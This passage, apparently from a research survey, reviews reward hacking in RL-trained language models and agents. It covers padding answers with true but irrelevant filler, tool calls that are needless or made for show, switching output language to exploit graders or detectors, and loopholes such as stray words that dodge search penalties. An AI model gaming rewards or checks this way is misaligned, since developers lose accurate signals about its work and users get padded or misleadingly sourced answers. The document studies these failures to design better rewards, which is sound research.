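Adding the detail term increased both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9 per cent. When the researchers read the answers, they found more statements that were true but general and irrelevant. This fits the invented example, in which safe statements raise both precision and the claim count. But the detail term may not have caused the whole change. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The researchers report no repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

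The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4 per cent and reduced precision only slightly. With all three terms and a small weight on detail, the win rate was still above half. Increasing that weight to 0.1 produced 44.2 supported claims per answer but cut the win rate to 45.7 per cent, so the padding had returned. By the researchers' own measures, adding the relevance term to the precision reward was enough, and they dropped the detail term from their main model by setting its weight, λ, to zero.

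That addition closely resembles the comparison that had failed for Wang and colleagues, since in both projects a judge compared the new answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The results may have differed because the exploits did. A judge can easily mark down an answer that wanders off the subject, but it may still prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one full of errors. The projects also counted claims differently. Chen and colleagues counted only supported claims, and precision barely fell when they raised the weight on detail.

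They also tried controlling length directly, using an older method called direct preference optimisation, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Because the more factual answer in a pair was often the shorter one, they kept only pairs in which the answers differed in length by no more than 10 per cent. The resulting model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original, and its precision was 67.8 per cent. But its win rate was only 37.8 per cent, so controlling length had not kept the answers useful.

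### True but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' reward still gives credit for what they call filler claims, which are true but do not address the question. One of their policies, trained without the relevance term, was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It responded that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named several others. This answer scored 0.93 on the factual part of the reward.

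An answer that only admitted ignorance would contain no claims, so it would earn nothing from that part of the reward. The relevance term adds at most 0.1, which could not have made such an answer score higher than the filler.

The relevance term deters padding better on subjects about which the policy can produce many supported claims. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73 on the factual term. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 0.78, but this gain of 0.05 is less than the 0.1 the answer would lose if the judge then preferred the original model's answer. This may be why the relevance term worked well on average but could still be exploited on questions about obscure people.

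Amatya and colleagues found filler in 36 per cent of the biographies written by the policy trained with this reward, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims. Other methods that give long answers produced filler at least as often, in up to 46 per cent of biographies. On a set of more general questions, about a quarter of the policy's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with a fifth for the untrained model, which is a small difference in the expected direction.

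Their training run was also too short to show the reward's full effect. It lasted 400 steps, 11 per cent of the original run, updated only a small set of added weights, and did not reproduce the gains that Chen and colleagues report. The amount of filler is probably an overestimate, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and on the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55 per cent of the model's "irrelevant" labels. The study establishes that adding filler raises the reward, but not that full training would produce more of it.

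### Scoring recall and precision together

Rewards based on recall lead to padding more directly. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of a conversation. A judge scored each prediction on how close it was in meaning to the real line and how much of that line's information it included. The scores rose throughout training, but the replies became verbose and over-accommodating. In blind comparisons with the real lines, two human annotators never preferred the trained model's reply, although they had preferred the untrained model's 36.5 per cent of the time. Gandhi and colleagues got better results when they dropped the judge and trained the model to assign a higher probability to the real lines. The best version won 49.75 per cent of comparisons.

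Rubric rewards have the same weakness if they measure only coverage. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, rewarding each answer for the weighted share of rubric items it covered. The answers became almost four times as long. In one example, the model answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then began answering the same question again, repeating this several times.

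Their alternative, FORK, scores precision as well as recall. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of roughly one sentence.
2. A grader decides which units help to cover each rubric item. Each item has one credit, which its units share equally, so three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each.
3. The grader sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold. The grader separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.
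4. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward combines it with recall:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, this is the harmonic mean from the invented example, and a higher β gives more weight to recall. With a harmonic mean, a high value for either precision or recall cannot make up for a very low value for the other. A simple average would give the trimmed answer in the earlier table 0.56 instead of 0.22. When Ryu and colleagues trained with a simple average, recall dropped from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent, while precision rose by only about two points.

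The table gives their main medical results. Recall, precision and length come from a test set called RubricHub-Medical, and HealthBench is an external benchmark. The win rates compare each trained model with the original. (The unit of length is probably characters, given that the limit was 2,000 tokens.)

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate, RubricHub | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
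| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage + two general items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The third row shows results for a simple patch. The researchers added two items to every rubric, requiring that answers contain nothing unnecessary and nothing false. This made little difference, perhaps because two items carry little weight in a long list. The win rates of 10.6 and 22.1 per cent that the abstract compares with FORK's are from another baseline, which adds rubric items during training. FORK's improvement over plain coverage is even larger.

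FORK's advantage over the judge's overall preference is much smaller, less than three percentage points on either win rate. For that reward, a grader judged whether it preferred the new answer to the original model's, taking coverage, necessity and correctness into account. FORK covered more of the rubric, so its additional components seem to have helped the policy keep useful content while cutting the rest. On science questions, where coverage alone had caused less padding, FORK with β at 1.25 raised the win rate from 38.6 to 61.5 per cent.

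However, the win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A variant of FORK that used precision criteria written for each question before training had a win rate of 20.7 per cent under the main instructions and 88.6 per cent under a second set taken from another project. FORK's win rate rose from 68.0 to 84.8 per cent. The researchers take the second test as evidence of robustness, and FORK did beat the original model under both sets. But if changing the instructions can reverse a clear loss, a win rate is a poor measure of how much better an answer is.

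The grader used in training is also least reliable at judging whether a unit is necessary, which is the judgment FORK most depends on. On 40 sample answers, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three larger models. This was the reason for the system of credits, which identified removable sentences better than asking the grader directly. Using a sentence as the unit may also create an exploit, since a policy could raise its precision by packing several points into one long sentence. The rule that one factual error disqualifies the whole unit would discourage this, and Ryu and colleagues do not report it happening.

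The results also don't show that FORK made the model more accurate. GPT-5.4, the main judge, gave FORK's answers 4.81 out of 7 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 under coverage alone and 4.90 for the original model. FORK's higher overall score came with better marks for completeness and safety. No clinician assessed the answers, so it is unclear whether the added medical content was sound.

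## Avoiding searches and tools, or calling them without need

An agent can pad its actions as well as its answers, by searching for facts it already knows or by continuing to search after it has found what it needs. The medical agent did the opposite and stopped searching almost entirely. Developers who notice needless searches often penalize each search, which can lead the agent to skip searches it needs.

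### How needless searches arise

A reward that depends only on the final answer, such as the one in Search-R1, does not penalize searches. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) explains that an agent can make an unnecessary search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so the habit can survive training. GRPO may even strengthen the habit, because it reinforces everything in a successful rollout, including useless queries.

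Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tracked unnecessary searching in an agent trained with an answer-only reward. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50 per cent. The researchers trained three models this way, and each resulting agent searched on every test question that its model could answer from memory.

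An answer-only reward does not always have such a strong effect. In the same evaluation, a Search-R1 agent built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.25 searches per question, compared with 2.94 for the agent Tang and colleagues trained on the same model. The Search-R1 agent also skipped the search on about one in six of the questions it could answer without searching.

Agents that work with images also call tools without need. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that most of the tool calls by such agents came on questions that a reference model without tools already answered correctly. In *SearchMaster* (2026), a policy that both writes search tasks and solves them began reopening documents it had already seen. Its developers added a penalty that grows with the ratio of opened documents to searches. The agent could lower that ratio by opening fewer documents, but also by making needless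 searches.

It is debatable whether a needless search counts as reward hacking. It often earns no reward by itself and persists only because nothing discourages it. The answer may be just as good, but the developers pay for the extra calls and the user waits longer.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each search costs c. The agent is right with probability p₀ if it guesses, and with probability p₁ if it makes k searches. Guessing earns p₀ on average and searching earns p₁ − kc, so guessing pays better when

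c > (p₁ − p₀) ÷ k

In other words, guessing pays when the charge is larger than the gain in expected reward per search. The three questions below are invented.

| Question | Right if it guesses | Right if it searches | Searches needed | Gain per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 90% | 94% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Obscure fact | 30% | 70% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Several linked facts | 10% | 40% | 3 | 0.10 |

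With no penalty for searching, searching gives a higher expected reward than guessing on all three questions. A penalty of 0.05 per search makes guessing better on the familiar fact and leaves searching better on the other two, which is probably what the designers want. At 0.15 per search, the three searches for the linked facts add only 0.30 to the expected reward before penalties and incur 0.45 in penalties, so the agent does better by guessing on the question it is least able to answer without searching.

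The gains from searching also depend on how well the agent searches. Early in training, its queries may be so poor that a search raises its chance of getting the obscure fact right from 30 to only 33 per cent. Even the search penalty of 0.05 would then make guessing the better choice, and the agent might stop searching before it had learned how.

GRPO adds a further problem because it divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If eight rollouts all give wrong answers, four after one search and four after none, those without a search get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the penalty c per search is 0.5 or 0.001. A penalty of any size therefore discourages searching on questions the agent always gets wrong, where it may most need to try a better search.

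### A uniform charge that ended in collapse

Tang and colleagues tested a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent searched far less, its accuracy stayed below that of an agent rewarded only for its answers, and training collapsed around step 250. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the agent skipping searches it needed. This fits the arithmetic above, though they do not give the size of the penalty and show the fall in accuracy only as a curve.

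GRPO may explain how a gradual decline in searching could become a collapse. Once no rollout in a group includes a search, the update has no successful search to reinforce, so the agent cannot easily start searching again.

The researchers also found that the right number of searches changes during training. The policy could answer 12.7 per cent of questions without searching at step 100, and 24.3 per cent by step 300. It's unclear how much of this increase came from new knowledge, since the policy may also have become better at giving answers in the form the reference answers required. Either way, a developer who decided at the start of training which questions needed a search would later be wrong about many of them.

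### Charging only for avoidable searches

The remedy in *SAAS* estimates whether the current policy needs to search for each question. The policy produces eight rollouts, four with search disabled and four with it available, and the program sets the charge from the results:

- If at least two of the four rollouts without search are correct, each search costs 0.05.
- If none of those four is correct but at least one rollout with search is, the charge applies only to searches beyond the fewest that any correct rollout used.
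- In all other cases, searching is free.

The search penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so using fewer searches does not raise the reward for a wrong or partly correct answer. In the first stage of training, the agent earns reward only for its answers. The penalty is added in the second stage, which begins when the agent's validation score stops improving.

The reward penalizes unneeded searches only when the answer is fully correct, but gives partial credit for overlapping words, so an agent can sometimes earn more with a slightly wrong answer. On a question that needs no search, an exact five-word answer after three searches earns 0.85. Adding one stray word lowers the overlap score from 1 to 0.91 but removes the penalty, so the agent earns 0.91. Tang and colleagues do not report that the agent used this exploit.

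The table compares their method with the answer-only reward, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, answer-only | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The method cut searches by 43 to 67 per cent and avoided the collapse. On the 7B model, accuracy hardly changed on the three sets of single-fact questions, but it fell by 4.0, 3.3 and 2.7 points on the three largest sets that require several linked facts. It rose by 0.8 points on a fourth such set, which has only 125 questions. Tang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the method did not compromise accuracy. The agent probably still skipped some searches it needed, possibly because a single lucky rollout with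 few searches sets the allowance for the whole group.

Both the timing of the search penalty and the repeated estimates of the need for search seem to matter. On the 3B model, accuracy fell from 45.8 to 40.9 per cent when the researchers applied the penalty from the start, and to 42.8 per cent when they estimated the need for search only once, using the untrained model.

A further test varied how many correct guesses out of four marked a question as needing no search, and its results are harder to interpret. When one correct guess was enough, accuracy was 43.1 per cent, which suggests that lucky guesses distorted the training. Requiring three or four should have made the penalty milder, but accuracy still fell, to 43.7 and 43.0 per cent respectively. The researchers report no repeated runs, so chance may account for some of these differences.

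### Difficulty and past success as guides

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also force some rollouts to do without tools, at least two in every sixteen. Their method, EAPO, multiplies each rollout's reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of the sixteen rollouts that were wrong, β is 1 in the main experiments, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. Suppose a correct rollout made two extra calls. If twelve of the sixteen rollouts were right, it keeps 35 per cent of its reward. If only two were right, it keeps 89 per cent, so the agent can still explore on hard questions at little cost.

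The formula can still favour guessing on questions of medium difficulty. Suppose the agent is right half the time without tools and 95 per cent of the time with one tool call. If at least one rollout without tools is correct, a correct rollout with one call receives about 44 per cent of the full reward. Calling the tool then earns 0.41 on average, less than the 0.5 the agent earns by guessing.

This does not seem to have hurt benchmark results much. With Qwen2.5-7B, EAPO averaged an F1 of 51.6 on four sets of knowledge questions, against 46.8 for ordinary GRPO, and calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question. In mathematics, where the agent could run Python code, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 63.5 per cent but calls did not fall (0.96 against 0.99). The trained agent still made about one call per question on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, although the untrained model solved 90.2 per cent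 of them without tools. EAPO therefore reduced needless searches but left many needless Python calls, even though Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a simple arithmetic example.

*LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the fewest searches that have so far led the agent to a correct answer on each question, and penalizes searches beyond that number. Half of the reward is the F1 score. The other half is available only when F1 is at least 0.8, and it shrinks with each extra search. A perfect answer earns 1 with no extra searches, 0.74 with one and 0.61 with two.

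A wrong answer can't earn more than 0.4, so the agent loses little by searching when it is unsure. However, the stored search allowance can only fall. Training goes through the questions ten times with twelve rollouts each, and one lucky guess without a search would set the allowance to zero for the rest of the run.

LightSearcher also changes the prompt during training. Every five steps, a language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring rollouts and writes advice. The program adds this advice to the prompt, along with an example of a successful rollout. Lan and colleagues tested these parts separately on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

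| Training method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 51.3 | 2.16 |
| GRPO + charge | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| GRPO + advice and examples | 54.5 | 2.06 |
| All parts | 54.1 | 1.62 |

The search penalty alone halved the number of searches but lowered F1 by two points, so basing it on past success did not prevent a loss of accuracy. With the advice and examples added, the penalty reduced searches by less and lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. The full method made 39.6 per cent fewer searches than *ReSearch*, an earlier agent rewarded only for its answers, with similar accuracy over four sets of questions.

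Some of the saving may again have come from skipping necessary searches. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the LightSearcher agent averaged 1.26 searches when it was wrong and 1.34 when it was right, whereas *ReSearch* made more than two in both cases. Lan and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to limit its efforts on questions it was unlikely to answer. That saves money, but an agent that gave up too early would behave the same way.

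### A precision term that was enough

A single change to the reward stopped needless calls in *One Policy Is Enough*, a study of chemistry tools by Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026). The agent had to chain several tools, for example by looking up a compound's number in a database and passing it to another tool that returns the molecular weight. Each question came with a reference list of the required calls, 3.15 on average.

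In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for recall alone, meaning the share of the listed calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Extra calls carried no penalty, and the agent averaged 18.33 per question. Half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It called 98 per cent of the required tools, but in 97 per cent of episodes it used up its budget without giving an answer.

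The researchers then replaced recall with F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision over the agent's calls. If the reference list has three calls, an agent that makes those three and fifteen others has a recall of 1 but an F1 of only 0.29. With this reward, the agent made 3.06 calls per question and always finished. Its F1 for choosing tools was 92.1, compared with 32.8 under recall alone. Two other rewards with a precision term also kept the number of calls within 0.1 of the reference and eliminated failures to answer.

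One patch was probably enough because the reference list exposed missing calls as clearly as extra ones. Under a fixed penalty per call, an agent can avoid the penalty by skipping a necessary search, but when calls are scored against the list, skipping one lowers recall. Search agents rarely have such a list because the number of searches they need depends on their existing knowledge.

Dariani and colleagues ran this comparison for only 100 steps on one model, so a longer run might have revealed another exploit. Their preferred reward also ignores the final answer. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised its F1 for choosing tools from 94.8 to 95.9, but the share of final answers that a judge accepted fell from 69.5 to 64.0 per cent. That is a drop of 11 answers out of 200 and may be chance, particularly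 as the share rose by about three points for the two other models.

### Calling tools for show

An agent can call tools without using what they return, and counting its calls will not reveal this. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for agents that call tools in the correct format and often answer correctly, but whose reasoning does not depend on the results. This matters even when the answer is right, because the user may believe it rests on retrieved evidence when the model supplied it from memory.

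One test replaces the text inside a tool's response with the single word "content" and leaves the surrounding structure intact. An agent that relies on the response should notice that it contains nothing useful. DeepResearcher, an agent trained with rewards for format and correct answers, wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next step. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the response as unhelpful and wrote that it would try another tool.

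Ma and colleagues say they saw this contrast consistently, but they show only one example and give no rates. The comparison also favours their agent, because its training rewarded it for reacting to replaced evidence. A stronger test would measure how often each agent's final answer stays the same when the evidence disappears.

They also cite how agents divide their calls among tools. When they retrained DeepResearcher with more tools, 94.6 per cent of its calls went to web search and only 3.2 per cent to the browser that reads full pages. This is weaker evidence of tool-call hacking, since an agent could rely heavily on one tool and still use its results.

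Proof-of-Use requires the agent to begin each step after a tool call by stating whether the results were helpful and, if so, citing the passages it will use. The reward is the average of three parts:

1. The citation score is +1 for a step whose verdict and citations are valid and consistent, and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
2. The sensitivity score tests one step. If the agent's verdict was "yes", the program replaces the cited passages with irrelevant text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If the verdict was "no", it inserts a plausible passage and measures how far that probability rises.
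3. The answer score combines a judge's rating of how well the cited evidence supports the answer with its rating of correctness. The weight shifts towards correctness as the agent improves.

For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the evidence is removed, the sensitivity score is 0.7. The score directly rewards the agent for recognising whether a passage is relevant. It doesn't show that the final answer depends on the passage, because an agent could learn to give accurate verdicts and still answer from memory. The support rating doesn't show this either, since a remembered answer may agree with the evidence.

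The reward may also encourage needless searches. A rollout that never calls a tool gets a citation score of 0 and, apparently, a sensitivity score of 0. Late in training, when the answer score depends mostly on correctness, a correct answer from memory would earn about 0.33. Because the reward has no correctness gate, a wrong answer with valid citations and a sensitivity score of 0.5 would earn more, at 0.5. *Proof-of-Use* analyzes which tools the agent calls but not how many calls it makes, so it is unclear whether the agent searched needlessly.

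Even so, a judge rated the trained agent's accuracy between 4 and 11 points higher than DeepResearcher's on seven sets of questions, with both agents using the same tools. On a set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered Proof-of-Use's score from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from using evidence. Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge's ratings of correctness, so judge-based results may favour it. It scored slightly below the original DeepResearcher on two of the seven sets when measured by word overlap with the reference answers. Its training also started with example rollouts from GPT-5. Training on those examples alone produced a much weaker agent, but Ma and colleagues do not report a run that combined them with the ordinary rewards for format and correct answers.

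## Switching the output language

The medical agent's last shortcut was to answer English questions in Chinese, which Ji and colleagues blamed on a checker that they thought missed contradictions in Chinese text. A policy that can write in several languages may change language for at least three reasons:

- The grader misjudges some languages. It may accept wrong answers in one language or refuse correct answers in another, and either error can make switching pay.
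- The reward ignores language. The policy can then use whichever language gets the most answers right, or wander between languages for no gain.
- The response has a token limit, and some languages need fewer tokens to express the same content.

The evidence is strongest that policies drift into another language when the reward ignores language. Graders make different errors in different languages, but it is much less clear that policies switch language because of those errors. The evidence that token limits cause switching is only indirect.

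### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the problem widely known in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the tags around the reasoning. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response.

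DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the underlying model, which had learned mainly from English and Chinese text. The reward didn't discourage it, because the answer to a mathematics problem is usually a number and earns the same reward whatever language the reasoning is in. The medical agent's switch, by contrast, affected the answer the checker graded.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added example solutions and a language-consistency reward:

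language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

The program added the language reward directly to the other rewards. The language reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language still received it in full.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the language of the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent during training. With it, language consistency remained stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

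### A larger cost in later measurements

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found a larger negative effect. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and tested it on competition problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table averages their results over the five languages. A program identified the language of each line of reasoning. The last column counts correct answers with at least 90 per cent of those lines in the language of the question.

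| Training | Lines in the question's language | Correct | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples in the five languages | 88.9% | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, correctness only | 7.3% | 40.0% | 0.1% |
| Correctness + language reward | 98.2% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| Progressive code-switching | 97.6% | 38.3% | 37.1% |

When rewarded only for correctness, the policy reasoned almost entirely in other languages, mainly English. Wang and colleagues say this run started from a fine-tuned model. If they mean the model in the first row, reinforcement learning removed nearly all the language behaviour that fine-tuning had taught.

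Adding 0.1 to the reward for responses in the right language restored consistency but lowered accuracy by eight points. The model may reason less well in Korean than in English, which would explain part of the loss. But accuracy also fell on English questions, from 46.1 to 39.8 per cent, and those required no change of language, so some of the loss must have another cause, such as a less effective training run.

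Progressive code-switching, the researchers' own method, avoided most of this loss. They first fine-tuned the model on English solutions with 30 per cent of the steps translated. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if enough of its lines were in the question's language. The required share started at 10 per cent and rose by ten points, up to a maximum of 95 per cent, whenever 90 per cent of the correct answers met it. The final policy's accuracy was less than two points below that of the policy trained for correctness alone, and on a four-billion-parameter model the two were level.

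The gradual increase seems to matter. When the researchers instead made the bonus proportional to the share of lines in the right language, the policy switched sooner but was less accurate throughout training.

Their work also suggests that a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model might have slowed the medical agent's move into Chinese. Their own penalty slowed the move into the target language so much that they reset the reference model whenever the policy had moved too far from it.

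### Exploiting the language reward

A language reward is also a proxy, so a policy can exploit it. Wang and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker, a method that combines a language reward with a judge's score for how well the reasoning aligns with English reasoning. A standard language detector classified each response as a whole. The policy learned to write supposedly Thai reasoning that contained many English and Chinese words. The researchers argue that it included just enough Thai to pass the detector and used English and Chinese to raise the judge's score.

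The same kind of detector had worked fairly well without the judge, so the judge's reward may have made the detector's weakness worth exploiting. The share of answers that were correct and at least 80 per cent in the right language was 38.2 per cent, but it fell to 22.9 per cent when the threshold was raised to 95 per cent. For progressive code-switching, the same change reduced the share only from 37.9 to 34.3 per cent. This comparison favours the researchers' own method because they trained it on the same line-by-line measure they used for testing. That measure may have a loophole too, since a short Thai line counts as much as a long English one.

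Some of these exploits can be found before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tried 28 attacks on their reward before running it. One hid English reasoning inside a code block, which the language count excluded. Another used fluent Greek filler with no calculation and had received full marks under a draft of the reward.

### A policy that kept reasoning in Greek

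Kirouane and Petrocheilos expected a reward for correctness to undo their model's habit of reasoning in Greek. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reasoned in Greek on none of 5,156 Greek questions before fine-tuning and on 98 per cent afterwards. They then trained separate copies with GRPO, using different rewards. Each run had 2,000 prompts, most of them pairs of the same problem in Greek and English.

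| Reward | Reasoned in Greek | Omitted the requested answer line | Reasoned in English when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 97.98% | 24.1% | 44.8% |
| Random | 98.06% | 22.1% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 98.22% | 2.5% | 48.8% |
| The same + language | 98.02% | 5.6% | 45.9% |
| The same + obeying language instructions | 98.27% | 2.8% | 53.9% |

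The drift did not occur, so the language term had nothing to correct. Accuracy was 77.2 per cent with and without it. The term may have made the policy slightly less likely to reason in English when asked, but the difference was about three points and came from comparing single runs. A reward for following language instructions had a clearer effect, which suggests that designers should first decide whether they want the policy always to match the language of the question or to follow the user's language instructions.

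The policy may have produced too little English reasoning for GRPO to reinforce. If 2 per cent of rollouts were not in Greek, about 85 per cent of groups of eight would be entirely in Greek. English also offered little advantage. When the researchers varied only the reasoning language on the same questions, accuracy changed by 1.4 points, which is within the noise.

The run was also very small, producing 16,000 responses compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and it updated only a small set of added weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos cite two earlier studies in which GRPO did cause drift. In one of them, rewarding only correctness reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language term to the reward restored it without lowering accuracy.

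The experiment also provides a weak test of the token limit. Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English on the models used, so a limit that allows 1,200 English words allows only about 500 Greek ones. Responses that didn't finish within 1,536 tokens earned nothing for correctness. The policy kept to Greek even though it could have written more within the limit in English. But if it almost never tried English, it had little chance to learn that English would fit better.

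A token limit may explain some of the losses that Wang and colleagues measured. Their language reward lowered scores by 9 to 11 points in Japanese, Korean and Thai, but by only 4 to 7 in French and Portuguese. Text in Japanese, Korean and Thai often needs more tokens for the same content, and the researchers did not test substantially longer limits. The losses could therefore reflect weaker reasoning, reasoning cut short by the limit, or both.

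### Graders that refuse correct answers

A grader can also favour a language without accepting any wrong answers. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) studied a rule that accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference. They gave three models 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, and collected eight answers to each. A separate program that recognised different ways of writing the same number determined which answers were correct. The table shows the share of correct answers that the exact-match rule rejected.

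| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

The rule accepted no wrong answers in any language, because a wrong number does not match the reference. But it also rejected correct numbers if the model added anything to them. Qwen3-8B often put angle brackets around its Japanese answers, which caused 307 of the 308 rejections in that language. The other two models had the most trouble in English, where they added formatting marks. The errors therefore came from each model's formatting habits rather than from a general difficulty with one language.

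These refusals are the opposite of an exploit, since the policy loses reward it has earned, but they could still encourage it to switch to English. Qwen3-8B answered 75 per cent of the Japanese problems correctly, but after the refusals it would earn an average reward of only 0.27, compared with 0.83 on the English versions. If it did equally well by answering Japanese questions in English, switching would roughly triple its reward. With a perfect grader, the averages would be closer, at 0.75 for Japanese and 0.95 for English.

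Zhou and colleagues warn that training with this rule would suppress correct Japanese reasoning. It might, but GRPO compares answers to the same question. If one correct Japanese answer has brackets and another does not, the update favours the one without, so the policy can learn to drop the brackets and keep the Japanese. If every answer has brackets, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing. The researchers did not measure whether any policy switched language.

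Asking for a bare number in the prompt removed most of the problem, reducing the difference in error rates between languages to 1.3 percentage points before any further training. For Qwen3-8B's Japanese answers, considering only the number would have reversed 94.8 per cent of the refusals.

The results provide little evidence about the medical agent's checker, a language model that judged whole claims. Such a checker can accept false claims and reject true ones. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these judges vary in reliability across languages, but they did not test whether a policy learns to exploit the difference.

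### Telling a hack from a side effect

A translation test could separate the possible causes. Researchers would take answers from the policy that switched languages, translate them without changing their claims, and give both versions to the same grader with the same evidence. If the scores differ, the grader is responding to the language, and a reader fluent in both languages could then check which score is wrong. The answers should come from the policy itself, because made-up test cases can miss patterns in its output. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set of answer formats, the exact-match rule had an error rate of about 71 per cent in all three languages.

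If the scores are the same, the next step is to have the policy answer the same questions in each language, first with the usual token limit and then with a much higher one. If one language's advantage disappears under the higher limit, this suggests that the policy was running out of tokens in the others, whereas an advantage that remains suggests that the policy works better in that language.

Switching the output language is a hack if it raises the score only because of the grader's errors. This includes switching to avoid wrongful refusals, although the sensible response in that case is to repair the grader. If the policy switches because it solves more problems in English, the switch is a side effect of rewarding only correctness. That may be acceptable when users need only a number, but not when they need to follow the reasoning. If switching brings no advantage, it is drift that the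 reward did not discourage.

A language term in the reward makes most sense when the language is part of the task. For example, *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes a reward for tool calls that checks whether the arguments are in the user's language and distinguishes calls whose only fault is the language from calls with the wrong structure.

By this standard, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixed reasoning was a side effect, while M-Thinker's mixed text looks like a hack of the language detector. The medical agent's case is unresolved until someone runs the translation test on its Chinese answers.

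## Which shortcut is found first, and which follows a patch

A policy seldom exploits all of a judge's flaws at once. The medical agent, for example, shortened its answers, then stopped searching, and finally switched to Chinese. Lyu and colleagues propose a way to predict which exploit will start spreading first. They recorded the scores behind their predictions before each training run, so the results could prove the predictions wrong.

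### How often an exploit earns reward

Since training can reinforce only exploits that the policy tries and the judge accepts, the prediction combines two rates. Propensity is how often the policy tries the exploit before reinforcement learning starts, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the two gives the exploit's exposure. With N rollouts in each training step, the exploit initially earns reward at this rate:

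rewarded attempts per step = N × propensity × false-positive rate

The two exploits below are invented, and N is 256, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

| Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Rewarded attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 60% | 6.1 |
| B | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

A is rewarded almost three times as often as B, so if an exploit becomes common after a roughly fixed number of rewards, A becomes common first, even though B would seem more worrying to someone who tested only the judge. If a patch blocks A, B becomes common instead, but this takes about 2.7 times as long as it would have taken for A.

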